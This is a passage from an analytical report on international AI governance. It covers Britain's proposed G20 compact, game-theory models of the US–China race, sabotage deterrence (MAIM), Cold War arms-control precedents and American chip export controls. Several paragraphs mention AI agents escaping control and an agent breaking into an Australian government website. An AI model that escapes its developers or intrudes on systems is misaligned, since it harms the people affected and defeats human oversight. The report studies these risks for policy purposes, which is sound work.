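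China also has a commercial reason to resist a limit on development. Its companies give away capable open-weight models, a strategy Semafor compares to the flood of cheap solar panels that helped China dominate that market. Demand for the Chinese models grew after Washington abruptly restricted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, which disrupted foreign companies and governments that relied on them. China gains influence each time its companies release a better free model, and a development limit would slow those releases.

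China also gives up very little by supporting the UN. The panel cannot prescribe policy, the Dialogue does not negotiate binding rules, and China can veto Security Council resolutions. Its support is therefore weak evidence about whether it would accept a real constraint from the UN. It is better evidence for other kinds of cooperation, such as shared incident reporting, which would fit Fu's request for emergency response mechanisms and Xi's for greater awareness of risks.

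### Britain's Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the most ambitious current proposal from a third country on 30 November. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes both powers, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The four guardrails appear in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
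- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of these caps development, but the requirement for human control could become a limit if governments took it literally. Burnham's main fear is recursive self-improvement that people can't follow. A company that let AI systems design their successors without people able to understand or interrupt the work would violate the requirement, and would have to slow down or keep people involved. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion in public, but the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants human control "at every level" of AI development.

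Britain can offer expertise through its AI Security Institute, whose budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that its American equivalent receives. The institute tests American models and in August tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries, and the institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. An institute that both powers trusted could run the same tests on both countries' models, but China might not trust one that belongs to a close American ally.

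The G20 has discussed AI in friendly terms but agreed on little. Its main product on AI is a set of non-binding principles from 2019. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, studied 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in the passages on AI governance. He considers this proof that cooperation can survive hostility elsewhere. The finding falls short of proof because diplomats routinely remove hostile language from joint statements, and over the same years the two powers fought a trade war and the United States cut off China's access to advanced chips. In November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the G20 for a global AI compact at a summit that the United States boycotted (The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*).

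The compact could also come too late for the danger that prompted it. Amodei forecast a far more damaging escape by AI agents in the 6 to 12 months after September 2026. The G20 leaders will not meet until 27 and 28 November 2027, in Manchester (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Burnham concedes that the world cannot wait for the summit (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). G20 statements also need consensus. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation, and he could refuse to sign or agree only to a text as loose as New Delhi's.

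### What could middle powers do by themselves?

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, which have influence but do not lead in AI. Some proposals would have them share test results and incident reports. The most ambitious, from campaigners against superintelligence, would have them ban its development at home and then put economic pressure on the United States and China until both joined the ban.

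Other countries have one strong form of leverage, the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. If these suppliers jointly withheld their products, both powers would struggle to expand their compute, although the chips already in data centres would keep working. A threat to do this isn't very credible, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, all three economies would lose enormous sales, and either power could retaliate.

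Access to markets is a more practical tool. The EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based, to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. But a company could withhold a model from Europe and keep using it in its own laboratory, where recursive self-improvement would take place. Middle powers also have much to lose if they are denied access to models. The disruption in June showed that Washington can cut foreign customers off from a leading American model with a single order.

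The incidents give other countries a claim to be involved. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June, and Burnham says that someone used AI tools in the November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Affected countries could agree on what counts as an incident, pool their evidence and require any developer operating on their territory to report incidents. They would not need US or Chinese permission to do this, but they could not stop training runs in either country.

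### Should the two powers go first?

Supporters of universal forums argue that rules made by two countries would lack legitimacy everywhere else. Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A wider agreement would also cover places developers might move to. The UN also provides continuity, since the Dialogue is already scheduled for May 2027, while nobody has confirmed that the November round of US–China talks took place.

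Komaitis (2026), in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, adds that rivalry is a reason to talk. He cites Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who met in Geneva in 1985, at a dangerous point in the Cold War. They settled very little but began a relationship that mattered later. This is a good argument for dialogue, but the two superpowers met alone, so the example supports bilateral talks at least as well as talks through the UN.

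The case for starting with the US and China is mostly practical. They have nearly all the frontier developers, so an agreement that left out both countries would restrain almost none of those companies. Two governments can also settle a text much faster than the UN's 193 member states. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted in July that agreement among all the member states was "almost impossible". Even for bilateral talks, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest agenda in which technical experts exchange methods for dealing with shared dangers such as cyberattacks, and both sides leave out chip controls.

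Nuclear history suggests that talks between two powers and wider negotiations can work together. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for a decade and could take on the inspections. The superpowers had to agree first, but the treaty would have been much weaker without an institution ready to check compliance and other countries willing to join.

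The United States and China would almost certainly have to agree to a limit on AI development before other countries did, because they would bear nearly all the burden and no UN body could force them to accept it. Other countries or international bodies could start work on less demanding agreements first. For example, the US–China incident channel still has no published definition of an incident, and it could use the definition Bengio asked for. If the scientific panel or a group of middle powers wrote that definition, Washington and Beijing could adopt it without either having to accept the other's wording.

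## Why would rivals sign agreements while they are still racing?

Rivals sign agreements during a race when they share a danger they can reduce without changing who is ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union did so repeatedly while building tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. An agreement that slows the race itself is harder to reach, because either side could use the slowdown to overtake the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps work out how much trust each kind of agreement needs.

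### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Suppose two countries each choose between racing to build more capable AI and holding back. The table gives one country's payoff for each combination of choices. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Two countries get 4 each if both hold back, but only 2 each if both race, because racing raises the risk of disaster. A country that holds back alone gets nothing. If its rival holds back, a country does better by racing only if racing alone gets it more than 4.

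If holding back is worth 4 to a country when its rival also holds back and 0 when the rival races, while racing is worth 3 and 2 in those same cases, each country does best by copying its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Both countries want to hold back, and only the fear that the other will race stops them. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is worthwhile when p is at least 2/3.

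If a country gets 5 for racing alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other. When the rival holds back with probability p, racing gives 2 + 3p on average, which is more than the 4p from holding back, for any p. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer 4. Trust doesn't help, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back could still gain by racing.

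Li Yan, the Chinese state researcher who wrote about the Washington summit, called the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the same argument with a formula. In the formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, after the rival's is multiplied by a measure of how hostile the two countries are. Pausing alone makes a country less secure immediately, while the danger from misaligned AI comes later, so each country cuts safety work to the minimum.

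The same formula also gives a reason to sign an agreement. If the number is 1, only the gap between the countries matters, so two countries that give up the same amount of capability lose no security. Intense rivalry therefore reduces the security they lose by slowing down equally, but it also makes it more dangerous if one of them breaks the agreement. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that harms both countries.

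Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include that catastrophe. In their model, two states either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of disaster, or pause. They describe four situations:

- If a state considers the disaster costly enough, it pauses out of self-interest, whatever its rival does.
- At a somewhat lower cost, the two states are in a stag hunt.
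- At a lower cost still, both race. This is most likely when they are almost level, because a small burst of speed could decide the winner.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

A joint pause is easier when the winner of the race would gain less, and when it is uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model shows that a pause can be rational, but whether it is rational now depends on how much each government fears losing control. A government that calls the danger a hoax, as Trump has, would count the harm from losing control as close to zero.

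The danger can also be hard to see from one round to the next. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 points each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose safety, but unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything at the end. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each in total. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so safety is better for both once the final risk exceeds about 13%. The unsafe choice still earns more points in every round, and in the experiment, falling behind drove players to choose it. China, as the country behind, would feel that pressure more.

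### How quickly must each side discover cheating?

Countries face the same choice repeatedly, so each can punish cheating by racing later. The threat of punishment can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries hold back until one discovers the other cheating, after which both race in every later round. Cheating takes k rounds to discover. Each country values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now, where d, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

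A country that keeps the agreement gets 4 in every round, which is worth 4/(1 − d) in total, where d is the discount factor. A country that cheats gets 5 for k rounds and 2 in every round after that, which is worth (5 − 3dᵏ)/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when dᵏ is at least 1/3.

At d = 0.8, keeping the agreement is worth 20. Cheating is worth 18.9 if discovery takes four rounds and 20.1 if it takes five. The agreement therefore holds only if each side can discover cheating within four rounds. If AI progress raised the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 8, that limit would fall to one round.

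Fudenberg and Koh study a more realistic race between two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete stop to the maximum. Safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. There is no risk while the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that point both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

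Under these rules, fear of disaster can make firms slow down without any government forcing them. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety research is. At intermediate levels both outcomes are stable, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. In one example, both firms would earn more if they both kept pace with safety research. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing.

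Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, while secrecy makes it harder. When firms can see a rival's progress only after it deploys a model, a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other responds. If the risk of disaster is intermediate, pacing then lasts only if the delay in seeing that progress is short enough, much as in the simple example. If the risk is high, pacing lasts however long the delay, because a firm that cheated would be too likely to cause a disaster that ruined it too.

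But neither firm in this model can win outright. A lead large enough for one country to dominate the other would remove the threat of punishment that keeps both sides in an agreement. In the earlier example with d = 0.8, if three undetected rounds of racing are enough to win, the cheat gets 5 in every round forever, worth 25, and the other side discovers the cheating in round four, too late to punish it.

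*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an early lead could compound until the rival had no practical way to catch up while the growth lasted. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers this unlikely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with some discoveries taking years to become useful products or weapons. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even a superintelligent system would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon in a rival's arsenal.

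What governments believe may matter more than who is right. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that if the United States doesn't win in AI, "then it's game over". An official who takes that literally has little reason to accept a limit on development, because a single successful violation by China would be fatal.

A warning channel doesn't depend on catching cheats in time, because a rival can't win the race by withholding a few warnings. A government that reports an escaped AI agent keeps its models, its chips and its pace of work. It also benefits directly, since the other government is less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. If the rival never sends a warning in return, the first government has lost some secrecy and can stop sharing.

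### The security dilemma

Two countries that want only to be safe can still end up racing. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. One state takes a step to protect itself, another sees a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive tools from offensive ones.

AI that finds software flaws is a good example. Ferguson describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to the model so they could find weaknesses in their own systems. But an attacker can use the same ability to break in, which Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, feared in September. In May, Anthropic had urged Washington to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese officials could easily read this as a plan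 to keep China vulnerable, even though it may sound like protection to Americans.

Ferguson considers China's fear rational and compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He worries that China might try to take control of Taiwan and its chip factories before the American lead becomes dangerous, but he offers no direct evidence that Chinese leaders are planning this. Mazarr notes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If the experts are right, China has less reason to panic and both countries have more time to negotiate.

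Governments can reduce the dilemma by promising not to do what the other side fears most. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states give assurances that their AI projects will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. Both proposals would limit how AI is used while letting development continue. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to resolve the dilemma, but thinks further steps could build on them.

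### Could threats of sabotage replace an agreement?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different way to stop either country from gaining a decisive lead. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one great power tried to build superintelligence, its rival would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that this threat would make the first power hold back. They named this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

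*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects could work because the data centres that train frontier models are too large and too hot to hide easily, many laboratories have poor security, and a determined state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A country could begin with minor cyberattacks and escalate only if its rival ignored them. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be fully automated AI research. If the threat were credible, neither country would be tempted to cheat on an agreement to gain a decisive lead, because the other would wreck the project before it succeeded.

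Critics doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are much more plausible, but companies can defend against them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if those defenses succeeded, the threat would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise the act that brings retaliation. Automated research has no such moment. The share of Anthropic's code written by Claude, for example, grew over many months, with no obvious day to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring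 a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

Even a clear trigger is useless if neither side can see when the other reaches it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would struggle to track a rival's progress reliably. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that they would have to see dangerous progress early enough to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at AI laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to spy on the work and sabotage it.

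The most serious objection is that MAIM could start a war. Mazarr points out that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without retaliation, whereas MAIM encourages each side to strike first. He and two RAND colleagues predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, and that agreed steps of escalation would make it easier to manage. Their point is fair for an unrestrained race, but not for one with working channels for warnings and reassurance.

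Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that China forces the United States to delay superintelligence by at least six months. He multiplies three personal judgements: an about 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that China acts if it expects this, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. He counts only sabotage that achieves such a delay.

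Both sides of this argument still need some kind of agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja see threats as a way to push governments towards inspections and transparency. Delaney thinks that without reliable checks, each country would be tempted to race in secret. Mazarr's alternative relies on hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, which would make an attack less tempting but any later limit on compute harder to check.

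### Six agreements from the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union signed all six agreements below while competing for military advantage. Other countries joined the Partial Test Ban and the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Agreement | What it limited | What continued | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Nothing | The entire arms race | Regular test messages |
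| Partial Test Ban, August 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests and the building of weapons | Seismometers, air samples and satellites |
| Incidents at Sea, May 1972 | Mock attacks and dangerous manoeuvres by ships and aircraft | Naval expansion and close surveillance | Each navy's own records and a yearly review |
| SALT I, May 1972 | Numbers of long-range missile launchers, and defences against missiles | Bombers, and adding warheads to each missile | Satellites, which both sides agreed not to obstruct |
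| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | Defensive research | No inspections |
| INF Treaty, December 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft, and those with longer ranges | Inspectors at bases and factories, as well as satellites |

#### What the superpowers could agree in 1963

The hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The Federation of American Scientists' history *Hot Line Agreements* shows how quickly governments can act after a scare. The United States proposed a direct link that December, and the two countries signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) reserved the line for emergencies. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used it to prevent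 Moscow from misreading American fleet movements.

The American negotiators thought it neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the hotline. This weakens the criticism that the US–China AI channel does not define an incident, because two leaders who want to talk can decide for themselves what is urgent. But a duty to warn, such as the one Chinese commentators want to discuss, needs a definition because officials must know when it applies.

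Kennedy (1963) called the hotline a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped for wider agreements. The Partial Test Ban followed less than seven weeks later. The negotiators had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they couldn't agree on how many inspections each country would allow on its territory. They instead banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside. Radioactive fallout declined, but the arms race continued, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

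China had no nuclear weapons in 1963 and denounced the test ban as a fraud that protected the existing powers' monopoly. It tested its first bomb in October 1964. China's complaint about Amodei's plan is similar, but a limit on frontier AI would need its consent, whereas the two superpowers could make a useful agreement without it in 1963.

Ferguson argues that China needs talks now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, although he notes that the Soviets would not discuss limits on their arsenal until they had caught up. The Cold War record supports him only in part. In 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, the two agreed on a hotline and a test ban, but neither agreement fixed the size of their arsenals. The Soviets signed SALT I, which fixed the number of launchers, only after they had roughly caught up. This suggests that China could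 accept warnings and bans on particular uses while it is behind, but would probably resist a limit that kept it behind.

#### Navies that kept talking

American and Soviet crews had been buzzing, blocking and sometimes colliding with each other at sea. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 banned the most dangerous behaviour, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships in a mock attack. It also required an annual meeting to review compliance, according to the *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*.

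The reviews continued through some very bad periods in US–Soviet relations. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around one American ship, the *Harlan County*, and two more incidents followed. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review. A legal adviser objected that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. He added that a delay might let the Soviets claim that Washington had broken the agreement. The Americans went to Moscow for the review in May but skipped most of the parties.

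John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". When the Americans complained of a pattern of harassment, the harassment stopped, and the US Navy in turn changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers. Nobody could force either navy to comply, but each had crews at risk and could retaliate the following week if the other misbehaved. This is close to the repeated game described above, because each side could discover cheating almost at once and neither could win the Cold War through a single violation.

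The United States and China have copied much of this arrangement, with poorer results. They agreed to regular talks on maritime safety in 1998 and to rules of behaviour in 2014. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, dangerous encounters may have continued for several reasons. The two countries disagree about which waters are international. American and Soviet officers discussed violations in private, and a Soviet admiral once admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and would be punished. Incidents with China now often appear on social media, where an admission would be humiliating. The US–China agreements are also between defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact, usually over Taiwan.

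#### When China did not answer

On 1 April 2001, an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea and made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*. Joseph Prueher, then the American ambassador, recalls in The Wire China that the Foreign Ministry was not taking the embassy's calls. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that he needed almost half a day to find someone to talk to, partly because most Chinese government offices were closed that Sunday.

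In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was used for spying. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused (CNN, 2023). A Chinese defence spokesman said the Americans had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a conversation (The Washington Times, 2023).

A duty officer might have solved part of the problem in 2001. In 2023, China refused the call as a show of anger, so no equipment would have helped. The AI channel could fail in the same way if an American system caused the damage and Beijing wanted to protest. But a written alert with technical details would still let Chinese engineers protect their networks while the diplomats refused each other's calls. The original hotline used teletype machines, so a message could arrive in writing without a conversation.

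China may also have less reason to ignore an AI warning than a call about a balloon or a spy plane. The Naval Institute article quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, who believed that Beijing wanted tense encounters at sea so that American forces would leave. An escaped AI agent in a Chinese power network would bring China no such benefit.

#### Limits that worked, and one that failed

SALT I, which limited missile development, shows how rivals can keep racing under a cap. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years because satellites could count them, but it didn't restrict the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't see. The United States had started putting several warheads on each missile in 1970, and the Soviets followed, so both arsenals grew more destructive during the freeze. AI developers could similarly get around a cap on training compute by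 using better algorithms.

SALT I still had some value. The accompanying Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty tightly restricted missile defences, so neither side had to build more missiles just to overcome them. Each country could also better predict what the other would deploy over the next few years, which made it less likely to build too much out of fear. A compute cap could offer the same reassurance even if it only partly slowed progress.

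The Biological Weapons Convention was more ambitious on paper because it banned an entire class of weapons. But it had no inspections, and a country that suspected cheating could only ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

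In the earlier example's terms, k was far too large, because the Soviet programme ran for well over a decade before defectors revealed its scale. The convention still survived. The United States had concluded that biological weapons were of little military use to it, so the breach gave it little reason to resume its own programme. Agreements without checks can survive when the banned activity is worth little to the countries that comply. That is encouraging for a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, but not for a limit on frontier models, which both governments value highly.

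The INF Treaty dealt with cheating more thoroughly. It eliminated an entire category of missiles, so finding one after the deadline would prove a violation. Inspectors could also watch the gates of a missile factory in each country around the clock. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Soviet Union had long rejected such intrusive inspections, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them because he wanted to reduce tension and military spending. A government can therefore accept terms it once refused if its leaders or priorities change.

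Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, and from 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The Trump administration withdrew in 2019, also complaining that China, which had never joined, was free to build as many of the banned missiles as it liked. An agreement between two leading powers can lose its value when a third country catches up.

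### Where the comparison with AI fails

During the Cold War, governments owned the missiles and could decide how many to build. Private companies build most frontier AI, and Delaney notes that in the United States they make many of the key decisions. Ferguson describes two races happening at once, one between the superpowers and one between roughly five companies. A promise by Washington to slow down would mean little unless the government could make American companies comply. Those companies would lose customers and investors, and the country would lose military advantage.

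AI is also much harder to define than a weapon. A treaty can ban missiles with certain ranges or forbid ships to aim their guns, but the same frontier model can write business software, design a drug and break into a power company. A ban on its dangerous uses would have to distinguish purposes that may look alike from outside. Biology poses a similar problem, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow a weapon. In this respect, the Biological Weapons Convention is the closest of the six precedents, and it is also the one a signatory violated on the largest scale.

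The United States and China also share a danger, because an AI system could escape its developer's control and harm both countries even if neither government wanted that. Each therefore has a selfish interest in the safety of the other's laboratories. This may make cooperation on accidents easier than it was in the Cold War, when each superpower mainly feared the other's intentions because a missile stayed in its silo unless someone launched it.

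The speed of AI progress is a more serious problem. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, and the INF negotiations took about six, with a long break. Launchers changed little in that time, so the treaties still covered the weapons that negotiators had set out to limit. If governments had started negotiating a treaty to cap models at GPT-4's level when the pause letter appeared in 2023, and had taken as long as SALT I did, they would have signed it in September 2025, when several companies were already selling much stronger models.

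## Do American chip controls make an agreement easier or harder?

American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and rented compute, so they already slow Chinese AI development. An agreed limit, by contrast, would need China's consent and would slow American companies too. Supporters of the controls think that a secure lead would let the United States slow its own development, and that it could offer China access to compute in a bargain. Critics think China won't accept limits from a government that is trying to keep it behind.

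### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models roughly half a year behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives IFP's current estimate as 6.5 months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a similar gap in hacking ability and names China's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in that field.

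Test scores can make the gap look much smaller or larger. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that a DeepSeek model had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the leading Chinese model at 47 points on a different index and the leading American one at 65, and suggested that the gap could widen to nine months. Anthropic had released a stronger model between the two reports. Converting a percentage gap into months also requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

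Trump said in September that the United States was at least a year ahead. None of these current estimates is that high, but they compare only released models, and American companies may have stronger ones they haven't released.

The gap in compute is far wider. IFP estimates that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute. It puts China's total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a standard unit. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% from American-designed chips. Such totals are very uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* gave a figure of only 2.5 to 2.8 million.

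Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its computing power at 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). If both groups' estimates are right, Colossus 2 alone has about a quarter as much compute as all of China.

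China has enough electricity for large AI data centres but too few good chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a data centre using Huawei's chips would do 40% as much computing with the same power supply. Huawei also lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. It does not expect the overall gap to close this decade.

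### What the controls restrict

In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its controls on chip exports to China and began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* sets out the conditions. The exported chips' combined processing power may be at most half that of the chips shipped to American customers, and they may not go to military users. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

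A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November made the restrictions on renting chips much tighter. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia processors in other countries' data centres without importing them. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger's capacity. Some operators already above it must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will judge these applications case by case too.

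The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need licences, because BIS fears that traders there will pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments.

The November rule could hurt Chinese developers badly. IFP had expected rented foreign data centres to provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Moonshot, which made Kimi K3, relies heavily on these centres. If it lost all overseas access, its major releases could come a year or more apart instead of six months, according to a person familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation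 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

But the rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress to pass a law covering such rentals, the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without the act.

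Some in Congress want much stricter controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, has proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. This would effectively limit AI development, but only in China.

Washington also depends on other governments, since much of the supply chain is outside the United States. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to bring partners together on minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. The first members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Membership doesn't exempt a country from the controls. Singapore, for example, is one of the five countries that now need licences. The partners complicate a bargain with China because some have their own export controls, which Washington can't trade away.

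### The dispute over distillation

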